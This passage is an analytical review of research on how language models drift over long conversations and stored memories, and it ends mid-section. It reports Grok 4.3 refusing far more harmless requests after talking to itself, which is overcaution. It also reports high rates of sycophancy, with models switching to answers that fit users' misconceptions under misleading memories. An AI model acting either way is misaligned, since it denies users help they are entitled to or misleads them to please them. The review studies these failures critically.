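Pure noise would also give a negative slope. When you roll a die repeatedly, a six is usually followed by a lower number, though nothing pulls the next roll down. The slope for independent rolls is −1, and four of the six fitted slopes were between −0.96 and −1.25. Taken literally, the steepest slope, −2.44, would make the divergence swing more widely every turn. Each fit also appears to use only the seven changes between eight turns, so the slopes are imprecise. Divergence didn't grow much over eight turns, but the results don't show that anything was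 holding it down.

Eight turns are too few to rule out slow growth. If $D_{\text{next}} = 0.97D + 0.03$, drift reaches 0.22 after eight turns, compared with 0.24 if every turn adds 0.03. Ordinary noise would hide that difference, yet after 100 turns drift would be 0.95 in the first case and 3 in the second.

Drift can also rise and fall within a short conversation. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) covers 449 voice sessions in older adults' care, each with about ten assistant turns. In sessions on physical wellness, the share of turns with drift rose from 3% at the start to 38% about two-thirds of the way through. Across all sessions, an episode of drift lasted about two turns on average, so an average over whole conversations would not show these changes.

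### Is GPT-4.1 a fair standard?

Llama and GPT-4.1 are different models and would choose different words even in their first reply, so much of the divergence that Dongre and colleagues measured may not be drift. A constant gap of 15 could mean that neither model changed, or that both changed in the same way, since the reference model reads the same conversation.

GPT-4.1 is therefore a poor reference for measuring how far another model has moved from its own original behaviour. A better reference would be the tested model itself, given the instructions and the latest message but none of its earlier replies. The paper is also inconsistent about how steady GPT-4.1 is. It reports the model's divergence from itself as below 0.05 in one place and about 0.7 and 1.8 in others.

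### What did the reminders do?

In the customer task, the team restated the goal at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 6–12%, and another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper also gives a second set of results, with much lower divergences and higher ratings, and doesn't explain the difference. In the writing task, the estimated final level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller Llama but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one.

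A reminder that works for only one turn can't change the final level in this kind of recurrence. In the levelling example, a single reminder that lowers drift by 0.5 leaves it only 0.12 lower four turns later than it would have been. Lowering drift by 0.1 every turn would reduce the final level from 1 to 0.67. A lasting improvement therefore needs repeated reminders, or one that stays in the context and keeps working.

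A stable rating can still be low. Without reminders, ratings of the simulated customers stayed fairly steady, but below 3 out of 5.

### Evidence from longer histories

*AMEL* (2026) had a model judge an item after a series of earlier judgements, 90% of which had gone the same way. The resulting bias was about the same across histories of 5 to 50 turns, which the paper's author links to the levelling-off account. But the experiment fixed the mix of earlier judgements, so it left out the feedback that could make drift grow, in which a biased answer becomes part of the history for the next one.

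The coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied included that feedback and ran to thousands of steps. Opus 4.1's drift stayed within 0.24 points of zero at each of the eight places they measured in the first 1,500 steps. The other three Claude models in this test drifted early, but their drift didn't keep growing with each later compaction. These results are better evidence of levelling off than those from the eight-turn task, though they mainly cover how the models answered questions about themselves.

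### Debates between models

Some researchers call the endpoint of drift an attractor, a mathematical term for a state, or set of states, that a process settles into from many starting points. In the levelling example, 1 is an attractor because $D$ approaches it whether it starts at 0 or at 5.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including zoos, the death penalty and free college. One model supported a position and the other opposed it. Some debates were between two copies of the same model and others between different models. The researchers converted each reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so the remaining differences would mostly reflect how a model argued.

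Ko and Geiping then compared where each model ended up when it debated its copy. To calculate a model's separation score, they took the average squared distance between its last replies and those of the nearest other model, then divided it by the spread of the model's own last replies. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. They treat scores above 1 as a sign of separate regions, but the score can't fall below 1 because the distance already includes the model's own spread. Two models with identical patterns of replies would score about 2, and only Gemini Flash scored well above that. The comparison with 2 is rough when one model's replies vary more than the other's.

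Silhouette scores give clearer evidence. They run from −1 to 1 and are higher when points are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The score was 0.07 when the researchers grouped the last replies by model and −0.03 when they grouped them by topic. The model therefore mattered more than the topic, but the groups were far from distinct. Models also ended in similar regions when the researchers repeated some debates or removed the assigned sides.

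It is less clear that the debates had settled by turn 20. If they were converging on a single attractor, replies on different topics should have moved closer together, but for five of the eight models they were further apart at the end than at the start. However, the openings were worded similarly, which may have made the replies unusually close at the start.

### Which model pulls the other?

When two different models debated, their last replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. The change ranged from 68% closer for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly further apart for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash.

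The models rarely moved equally. On a scale where 0 is a model's usual endpoint and 1 is its partner's, Claude Haiku moved 0.27 on average, while Nemotron moved 0.59. GPT-4.1 nano moved the most, 0.67, but it had only one partner. Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more often.

Some of this apparent pull could be chance. If a model's debate with its copy happened to end unusually far from another model's endpoint, its next debate would probably end closer to that endpoint, whoever the partner was. Repeating the debate between the same copies would show how large this effect is.

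The quality of the debates also declined. A judge model's average score for agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few. Its score for reliance on logic and evidence, on the same scale, fell from 0.41 to −0.19.

### "Spiritual bliss"

Anthropic described a stranger endpoint in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report it published with the model. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness. Many included Sanskrit, strings of emojis (one of the 200 conversations analysed contained 2,725 spiral emojis) or nearly empty messages that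 stood for silence.

Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and says it didn't deliberately train the model to behave this way. Ko and Geiping mention a proposed explanation, that each copy answers the other's warmth with slightly more warmth. This would resemble the way repeated phrases reinforce themselves, with two copies taking turns.

The setup also forced the copies to keep talking. When they could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after discussing philosophy and thanking each other but before the spiritual stage. Part of the pattern may therefore come from requiring a model to keep replying when it has nothing left to do.

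Later models from other companies do something similar. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had seven models talk to themselves for 60 messages. A judge model sorted the conversations into six phases, the last two of which counted as spiritual bliss. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached those two phases in the first half and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not reach them. This measure can't show whether conversations kept changing after they reached the final phase, because there was no higher phase to move to.

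An odd endpoint isn't necessarily harmful. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues put a finished conversation before a set of 300 dangerous requests, all five models with room to improve gave more safe replies than without it. The increase was larger after conversations that reached bliss, but those came mostly from different models than the rest. A conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer, so the spiritual content may not have been the cause. But Grok 4.3 also refused about six times as many harmless requests after talking to itself.

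### Paraphrases that alternate

Drift can stay bounded without settling on one value. For example, if $D_{\text{next}} = 1 - D$ and $D$ starts at 0.2, it alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found a similar cycle when models paraphrased a text for 15 rounds, receiving only the latest version each time. In one example, GPT-4o mini wrote that the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" in round 7, "acts as a protection" in round 8, and "serves as a safeguard" again in round 9.

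The team scored the similarity between versions two rounds apart, with 1 meaning identical. In English, the average score was 0.83 for GPT-4o mini and 0.60 for Llama 3 70B. By comparison, a text and its direct paraphrase scored about 0.32. The cycle probably occurs because paraphrasing is reversible. The model has to change the wording, and the previous version is a natural alternative.

The cycle continued when Wang and colleagues switched between prompts or models, or raised the temperature. When they showed the model the previous version as well as the current one and required a result different from both, it tended to rotate among three versions. Their method probably strengthened the cycles by generating ten candidates per round and keeping the most probable one. Choosing a candidate at random weakened the cycles.

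### What a human partner changes

In conversations between copies, nothing new enters after the opening except what the model writes. A person can bring in new information, correct a mistake or change the subject. The recurrence can include this if $u_t$, the effect of the user's latest message, replaces the fixed 0.3:

$$D_{t+1} = 0.7D_t + u_t$$

The level at which drift settles depends on what the user keeps sending. Suppose drift has levelled off at 1. If the user then changes the subject, so that $u_t$ falls to zero, drift falls to 0.70, 0.49 and 0.34 over the next three turns. If the user instead pushes harder in the same direction and $u_t$ rises to 0.6, drift rises towards 2.

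Anthropic's results are consistent with this. In automated safety tests, where another model questioned Claude and gave it particular tasks or roles, only about 13% of conversations reached the spiritual stage within 50 turns, while most of the open-ended conversations had reached it by turn 30. The tests differed in other ways too, but a partner that directed the conversation seems to have made the pattern less common. Qwen's return to its usual place on the Assistant Axis after a few ordinary questions about investing is consistent with such an effect.

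A correction may remove only the part of the problem that the user mentions. For example, invented addresses stayed in GPT-5.2's Android code after a correction. New information can also leave old errors in place, unless it leads the model to reconsider them. A user who welcomes the drift, like the simulated user who became attached to Llama, may never correct it.

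## What happens when stored memories meet the current conversation?

Starting a new conversation removes the old replies from the context, but stored memory can bring back a mistake from one of them. If the program saved a note containing the mistake, the model may receive that note weeks later.

### How a mistake gets from one session to the next

Paracetamol and acetaminophen are two names for the same painkiller, which can damage the liver in high doses. Suppose a user thinks they are different medicines and takes both for back pain. The mistake could spread like this:

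1. The user mentions the two medicines. The assistant explains that they are the same, and the user changes the subject. The memory program saves "User takes paracetamol and acetaminophen for back pain", without the correction.
2. A month later, the user asks how to get through a long flight with a bad back, and the program inserts the note into the context.
3. The model uses the note and writes a timetable with doses of both medicines.
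4. The timetable is now part of the assistant history. When the user asks about the flight home, the model extends it.
5. The program summarises the session and saves "User alternates paracetamol and acetaminophen when travelling". The next session about pain starts with both notes.

The second note came from the model's own timetable, so its agreement with the first is not independent confirmation. Step 4 is ordinary carryover, which Simhi and colleagues also observed for sycophancy.

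The loop stops if any step fails, but a regular user gives it many chances to succeed. Suppose whenever back pain comes up, the program inserts the note 80% of the time, the model follows it 40% of the time, and the program records the result 50% of the time. The chance of a new wrong note is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 16% per session. Over ten independent sessions, the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.84^{10}$, or about 83%.

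Those figures are invented. Researchers have tested parts of the loop, mostly the first three steps, but none of the experiments below follows a mistake all the way to a second note.

### Memories that leave out the correction

Bensal and colleagues tested the first three steps with a benchmark called MIST. In its standard chats, a simulated user insists on a misconception and the assistant politely corrects it. A model then answers a neutral question on the same subject, given either the whole chat or only the memories that Mem0, MemOS or Zep extracted from it. The benchmark has 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 moral dilemmas with two possible actions each.

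The sycophancy rate covers only questions that the model answered correctly with no history. It is the share of those on which the model switched to the answer that fitted the user's misconception. These are the rates for the moral dilemmas:

| Model | Whole chat | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 40.2% | 22.3% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 41.0% | 34.6% | 17.1% |
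| Qwen 3.5 | 6.4% | 55.3% | 47.9% | 21.0% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 46.7% | 30.6% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16.2% | 69.8% | 61.1% | 31.8% |

Models were much less likely to give up a fact. On the science and medical questions, the rates were 1.5–5.7% with the whole chat and 2.8–14.4% with memories, though MiniMax 2.5 did slightly better with MemOS than with the chat. A model would therefore probably catch the mistake about paracetamol more often than it would resist a user's moral view. Some of the switches on moral dilemmas may be milder failures, if the model took the user's stated norm as a guide to the answer the user wanted.

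The whole chat protected the models largely because it contained the assistant's objections. Bensal and colleagues compared chats in which the assistant agreed with the user to chats in which it firmly disagreed. With the whole chat, the disagreement cut GPT-5.2's rate on the moral dilemmas from 15.5% to 5.3%. With Zep, the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%, but with Mem0 it fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%. Mem0 extracts memories mainly from the user's messages, so it seldom stored the assistant's objections.

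A correction did reach the stored memory when the user accepted it. If the simulated user admitted the mistake before the chat ended, the rate was between 5.8% and 6.9% for all three systems. In the painkiller example, the note stays uncorrected because the user changes the subject.

Bensal and colleagues blame extraction for most of the effect, but the prompt that introduces the memories also matters. They combined two kinds of content with two kinds of prompt, with these results on the moral dilemmas:

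| Content | Minimal prompt | Memory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole chat, as plain text | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted memories | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Replacing the chat with memories added 10 to 15 percentage points, and presenting the text as memories added 4 to 9 points. A developer could therefore make some progress without changing the extraction step.

### Three repairs to Mem0

The team then tried three changes to Mem0, the system with the highest rates on the moral dilemmas. They tested them with GPT-5.2 and used a multiple-choice version of LoCoMo to check that the system could still recall facts:

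| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy, moral | Sycophancy, science | Correct recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be opinions or misconceptions | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Extraction from the assistant's messages too | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary instead of extracted facts | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The summaries were 15–25% of the original length, about as short as the memories such systems usually store. In a separate test, the sycophancy rate did not consistently rise or fall as summaries got shorter. The problem is therefore which details Mem0 keeps, not just how few.

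Neither of the two better repairs is ready for use. The researchers included the assistant's messages by relabelling them as the user's, so Mem0 often recorded the mistake and its correction as a single confused opinion held by the user. The summaries had no way to update old information, so contradictions would accumulate over months. Even with the summaries, GPT-5.2's rate on the moral dilemmas was twice its rate with the original chat.

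### Two weeks of real conversations

The simulated users in MIST spent a whole chat defending one misconception, whereas real users talk about many things. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 students at US colleges use a chatbot for their everyday queries for two weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and kept everything in one continuous conversation. Students averaged 90 queries and 34,416 tokens of context each.

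Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten, the forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the replies, and it matched the majority of three human raters 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation, and with a short profile that a model had distilled from that conversation. The last two columns show the change in percentage points:

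| Model | No context | Full conversation | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no clear change |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

For three of the five models, the profile had a far larger effect than the conversation it came from. The profile was much shorter, so length can't explain the difference. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues say this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. Testing the profile without the instruction would have separated the two effects.

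The full conversation's smaller effect may come largely from its length. When the researchers replaced the conversation with unrelated ones of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. In MIT News' *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that length may sometimes matter more than content. The Llama result is the least reliable because the team excluded the cases where the model produced gibberish, which were 38% of the real conversations and 55% of the unrelated ones.

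Strictly, the changes in the table also describe only the 8 of the 38 students who were neither men nor liberals, because they come from a regression with extra terms for those two groups. The extra terms weren't statistically significant, but in such a small study the true averages for all the students could still differ somewhat from these figures.

The students also rated, from 1 to 4, how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Having the conversation in the context made no clear difference by itself, but the explanations matched better when the model could infer the student's politics. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.24 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini when the model's guess was very accurate than when it made no guess. Part of this difference may reflect generous raters, because the same students rated the guesses and the explanations,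 and the regression doesn't adjust for how generously each student rated in general.

### Failure rates for 18 models

Pulipaka and colleagues tested more models, with stored memories that they wrote for the purpose. Their benchmark, PersistBench, puts an average of ten memories in the system prompt and then asks one question. In 200 cases, the question needs an objective answer but the memories contain a belief or a trait that could sway it. In another 200, the memories come from an unrelated part of the user's life and should not affect the answer. In the last 100, the model needs the memories to answer well. The table shows the percentage of cases each model failed:

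| Model | Sycophancy | Irrelevant memory used | Helpful memory missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59.0 | 4.0 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.0 | 17.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5 | 40.0 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.5 | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 13.0 | 53.0 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 94.0 | 33.5 | 30.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 96.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.5 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.0 | 49.5 | 10.0 |
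| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 98.5 | 38.0 | 14.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 99.0 | 47.0 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0 | 79.5 | 4.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 99.5 | 61.5 | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.5 | 56.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.5 | 76.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 100.0 | 91.0 | 12.0 |
| Grok 4 | 100.0 | 86.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100.0 | 59.5 | 4.0 |

These rates are much higher than a user would see in everyday chats. A search program generated many versions of each case and favoured the ones that made models fail. The researchers then checked the best cases on other models and had people confirm that the cases were realistic. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how common they are.

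The scoring also raises the first two columns. Each model answered those cases three times and failed if any of the three replies was bad. If each reply fails with probability $p$, the chance of failing the case is

$$1 - (1-p)^3$$

GPT-5.2's 59% would then correspond to a failure rate of about 26% per reply if all the cases were equally hard. If some were harder than others, the rate per reply would be higher, up to 59%.

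The memories themselves caused failures. When the team swapped memories between cases at random, the use of irrelevant memories fell by a factor of 2 to 12. When they removed the memories, sycophancy fell substantially. Sycophancy was least common on health questions, where it still averaged 89%, though there were only 17 such cases.

### Can reading and debate change a model's opinions?

Text that doesn't describe the user can also push a model towards an opinion. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for a position, gave them a task that added text to the context, and then asked again. They use "beliefs" to mean the positions a model states.

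For debate and persuasion, two models argued about moral dilemmas or about whether to answer a risky request. In the persuasion task, one of them tried to win over the other in ten rounds. For reading, the model received up to 80,000 words by or about conservative or progressive figures. For research, it searched the web and wrote a report. After reading and research, it answered 51 political questions. The table shows how often the stated position changed:

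| Model | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 9.5% |

AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), an article by the study's lead author, reports the figure for Grok 4. It opens by mistakenly saying that the model had been "trained" on 80,000 words of conservative philosophy. The researchers put the text in the context and never changed the model's weights, so a new conversation would start without the effect. The article later says that the effect needs no parameter updates. It also attributes the figure to conservative texts alone, although the paper's table gives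 it as an aggregate for reading.

Some of the changes may be due to chance. Models often give different answers when asked the same question twice, and the main results don't include a comparison in which the model answered again with nothing added. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its political answers after reading, but many of the changes cancelled out. Its answers moved 7.2 percentage points towards conservative positions after conservative texts, but only 1.4 points towards progressive positions after progressive texts.

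The debate results are too large for chance to explain easily, but "changed its beliefs" may misdescribe them. Half of the debates were about risky requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused such requests and was then more likely to persuade its partner that they were harmful. So GPT-5 may simply have become more cautious in some of these cases.

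The team also tested whether models responded to particular arguments or to the overall slant of a text. When they blanked out the 200 sentences most relevant to each question, Grok 4 still changed its answer in 90% of a small set of cases with conservative texts. They take this as evidence that models respond to the overall slant. But Grok 4 also changed 90% of its answers when it received only those 200 sentences, so either part of the text alone was enough to change most of its answers.

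Models also chose tools or actions that implied a position. As persuasion increased from two rounds to ten, the models' stated positions changed early and then levelled off, while their actions kept changing. Asking a model for its opinion can therefore miss part of persuasion's effect.

### Which wins, the old memory or the new information?

A good memory system has to deal with users who change their minds and with memories that conflict with better evidence. Xiang and colleagues tested both with MemSyco-Bench, which has five tasks:

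- **Facts:** the model answers an objective question despite a misleading memory. For instance, a user's love of a city doesn't make it the capital.
- **Scope:** a preference applies in one setting but not another, so a taste for concise writing shouldn't override a team report's detailed requirements.
- **Evidence:** a memory conflicts with verified information, such as when the user's favourite laptop has worse specifications than a rival.
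- **Updates:** the user's preference has changed, and the model should follow the current one.
- **Advice:** the model should use a valid memory to personalise its answer.

DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the following percentages of correct answers:

| What the model received | Facts | Scope | Evidence | Updates | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 74 | | | | |
| The whole dialogue | 62 | 79 | 60 | 78 | 60 |
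| Passages found by simple search | 59 | 79 | 84 | 78 | 49 |
| A-Mem | 61 | 83 | 83 | 73 | 58 |
| MemoryBank | 59 | 80 | 53 | 74 | 49 |
| MemGPT | 56 | 70 | 35 | 75 | 38 |
| Mem0 | 63 | 28 | 42 | 57 | 55 |
| SuperMemory | 59 | 74 | 1 | 73 | 42 |
| LightMem | 59 | 33 | 4 | 51 | 35 |

On factual questions, a misleading history lowered the model's score by 11 to 18 points. Giving the model the whole dialogue worked slightly better than every memory system except Mem0, but much worse than giving it no memory. In MIST, the whole dialogue had a far larger advantage over extracted memories, probably because it contained the assistant's corrections. A longer record can protect the model only if it includes something that contradicts the mistake.

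The scores on evidence vary so widely partly because some systems failed to retrieve the evidence. With Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, LightMem returned only the misleading memory in 89% of cases. A-Mem always retrieved both the misleading memory and the evidence, but Qwen3-8B still answered correctly only 26% of the time.

Old preferences caused a similar problem. Qwen3-8B was right 53% of the time when Mem0 gave it only the updated preference, but 26% of the time when Mem0 also returned the old one. Results also varied widely by model. With A-Mem, Qwen3-8B followed the current preference in 24% of cases and DeepSeek V4 Flash in 73%.

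In all these tests, the conflicting information came from the stored history and the user's latest message was neutral, so they don't show what happens when a stored note reads "User loves steak" and the user writes "I'm vegan now" in the current chat. The model probably follows an explicit statement like that in most cases, because it doesn't have to work out which information is newer. The old note could still return in the next session if the program never updates it.

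For opinions, it is harder to predict whether stored memory or the current conversation will have more influence, because neither MIST nor the debates that Geng and colleagues ran tested a remembered opinion against a new argument. In MIST, a user's moral view stored in memory often changed the answer, but nothing in the current conversation opposed that view. Arguments in the current conversation changed many answers in the debates, where no stored memory opposed those arguments.

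In one test, Xiang and colleagues asked DeepSeek V4 Flash "Are you sure?" after it had answered. This lowered its average accuracy by 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system. They conclude that the question reinforced the influence of misleading memories. But the largest losses, up to 46 points, came on personal advice, where using the memory was correct, so it seems more likely that the question often made the model abandon a good answer.

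### What would users lose without memory?

Without stored memories, users would have to repeat their allergies, plans and preferences in every new conversation. On the PersistBench cases where memories were useful, Claude Opus 4.5 failed only 2% of the time, and half of the models failed less than 17% of the time. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model but missed helpful memories in 23% of cases. Opus 4.5 also used irrelevant memories less often than most models, so a model can use memories well without using them in every answer.

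Stored memories can also help a model correct its mistakes. In another version of MIST, the user held the right view. With Mem0, GPT-5.2 corrected 87% of its wrong answers to moral dilemmas, compared with 72% when it had the whole chat. On science questions, it corrected 38% with Mem0 and 40% with the whole chat. The moral result is uncertain because GPT-5.2 initially got only about ten of the 200 dilemmas wrong.

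Filters that block harmful memories can also block useful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues inserted only memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question's. As they raised the required cosine similarity from 0 to 0.6, average sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14% and the use of irrelevant memories fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having a separate model choose the memories instead reduced the use of irrelevant ones from 50% to 31% but hardly changed sycophancy. A belief about the subject of a question is relevant to it, so a relevance filter will tend to let it through.

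Instructions have a similar drawback. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek V4 Flash to use memories only when appropriate. With the whole dialogue in the context, its accuracy on conflicts with evidence rose by 32 points, but its accuracy on personal advice fell by 13 to 21 points across the settings tested. Pulipaka and colleagues got their best results with a more specific prompt, which told the model to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts. It struck a better balance than an instruction to ignore memories by default.

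### Do memories and recent replies strengthen each other?

In the painkiller example, the timetable might make the model more likely to trust the note, and the note might make it less likely to question the timetable. To test this, researchers would have to vary the two separately. The same question would follow a misleading memory or none, and earlier replies that had accepted the mistake or had not. If $y_{MR}$ is the share of wrong answers, with $M$ and $R$ equal to 1 when the memory and the replies contain the mistake, the extra effect of the combination is

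$$I = (y_{11} - y_{01}) - (y_{10} - y_{00})$$

Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time with neither the memory nor the replies, 35% with only the memory, and 15% with only the replies. If the two effects add up, it will be wrong 45% of the time with both, and $I$ will be zero. A rate of 60% would mean they strengthen each other, and a rate of 36% would mean the replies add almost no errors once the memory is there.

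None of the studies above tested stored memories and the current conversation together, so any claim about their joint effect is an inference from separate results. Jain and colleagues gave each model either the conversation or the profile, but not both. Bensal and colleagues replaced the chat with memories rather than combining the two.

Pulipaka and colleagues came closest to testing this. They kept the memories fixed and placed 150 of their questions at the end of longer conversations, some leading up to the question and others about something else. Failure rates stayed close to those for the question alone, which suggests that a few ordinary turns don't change a memory's effect much. But most models were already failing nearly all the sycophancy cases, so recent turns could not have raised those failure rates much. The conversations also weren't designed to include earlier replies accepting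 or rejecting the user's belief.

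## Which changes to the history or to training reduce unwanted drift?

The simplest way to stop a model from copying its old replies is to delete them, but this can also remove work the user wants the model to continue. Other methods are meant to keep the useful parts. Some rebuild the history before each reply, which takes extra computation. Others train the model to depend less on its old replies, and others store the user's instructions separately from the conversation.

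### When does deleting the replies work?

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* calls a turn self-contained if the model can answer it from the user's messages alone, and referential if it depends on an earlier reply, as "sharpen sentence 2" does. When an agent uses tools, its earlier turns also contain the results of its actions.

The paper proposes a program called AC3, short for Agentic Conversation Context Curation, which works in three steps:

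1. A separate model call, the analyser, receives only the system prompt and the user's messages. It writes one complete, up-to-date description of the task.
2. A second call compares the assistant's earlier work with this description and lists what is right and what is wrong.
3. If the second call finds a problem, the program replaces the conversation with the task description, the work that passed the check and the user's latest message.

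This adds two or three model calls to each turn that the program analyses. The default version skips the first one or two turns and resets a conversation at most three times.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed on three benchmarks. The sharded tasks were ones that an earlier model had often failed:

| Benchmark | Full history | User's messages only | AC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
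| Sharded tasks | 60.4 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| CollabLLM, where a simulated user starts with a vague request | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| tau2-bench, telecom customer service with tools | 68.4 | 0.0 | 57.9 |

Sharded tasks are self-contained, so deleting the replies loses nothing essential. On tau2-bench, deletion removed the results of the agent's checks, so the agent repeated them until it ran out of steps and scored zero, as did two other models. AC3 avoided this failure but did worse than the full history with all three models. On CollabLLM, AC3 led the full history by three problems out of 40, but it had no lead with Kimi K2.6.

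The fourth test used real WildChat conversations. GPT-5-mini, the judge, preferred AC3's reply to the one written with the full history in 84% of comparisons, and to the one written from the user's messages alone in 86%. This result depends on the judge. On 51 replies by DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini preferred AC3 to using the user's messages alone, but GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7 all preferred using the user's messages alone.

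### Is the gain just extra computation?

AC3 uses more computation than an ordinary reply, so the team compared it, on sharded tasks only, with a program that used its extra calls to summarise the conversation faithfully. On a full set of 107 database tasks, GPT-5.4 mini scored 56.1% with the full history, 69.2% with the user's messages only, 75.7% with AC3 and 47.7% with summaries. The summaries took slightly more calls than AC3 and at least 1.6 times as many tokens. They repeated old mistakes, and none of 340 summaries identified an error by the assistant.

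On maths, AC3 may simply have given the model a second attempt. The analyser's output already contained the answer in 47% of cases, and on the other problems AC3 did no better than using the full history. On code and database queries, the analyser's output almost never contained the answer, but AC3 still raised scores by 26 to 30 points on hard problems.

AC3 is poor at separating useful passages from harmful ones. The team deleted 111 passages from the assistant's replies in 30 conversations, one at a time, and had the model rewrite its final answer after each deletion. Most deletions made little difference, but 16 raised or lowered accuracy by at least 25 percentage points, compared with about nine expected by chance. AC3 removed all the harmful passages that the team could trace, but it kept only 5 of 66 passages overall and none of the useful ones. Its gains must therefore come from restating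 the task, which is safe only if the user's messages contain the task.

### The analyser can copy the mistakes too

An analyser that receives the assistant's replies can repeat the misunderstanding it is supposed to catch. When the team included the replies in the first step, accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on maths, from 53% to 11% on code and from 32% to 8% on database queries. The reduced maths and code scores were lower than with no analysis. These were single runs on about 20 problems per task, but the fall was large in all three.

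Instructing the analyser to rely only on what the user had said did not solve the problem. In a separate test on a few maths problems, accuracy was 40% with this instruction and 80% when the program withheld the assistant's replies from the analyser. If a misreading gets into the task description, the second call treats it as the user's request and checks the assistant's work against it.

Withholding the replies causes a problem on turns that refer back to them. The first step doesn't have the text that "sentence 2" refers to, so that text reaches the new context only if the second step happens to copy it.

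### One conversation, three treatments

The paper works through a WildChat conversation in which someone is trying to build a Java program with a tool called Maven. Maven needs a JDK, the version of Java that includes a compiler. The assistant had told the user to install one, and had used an unreliable check to decide whether it was missing. The user followed the advice and then reported that the same error was still appearing. A model answered that message with each kind of history:

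| History | What it kept | What it lost | The model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | All the earlier advice, including the unreliable check | Nothing | New commands, but also some of the old advice and the same check |
| User's messages only | The errors and the user's setup | The advice the user had already followed | Install Java again |
| Rebuilt task | The request, the errors and the conclusion that Maven needs a JDK | The exact wording of the old replies, and the unreliable check | An explanation of why Maven might be using another copy of Java, with changes to two settings files |

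GPT-5-mini chose the answer from the rebuilt task at all seven turns it judged. Between the answers from the other two histories, it chose the one from the full history at three turns and the one from the user's messages alone at four.

The team chose this conversation as a favourable example. The rebuilt version also benefited from a second diagnosis, so removing old text wasn't the only reason it succeeded. If the user had asked why a particular command failed, the rebuilt context might no longer have contained that command.

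The classifier that Huang and colleagues trained is much cheaper than AC3, but it can only choose between the first two treatments.

### Resetting when the model becomes uncertain

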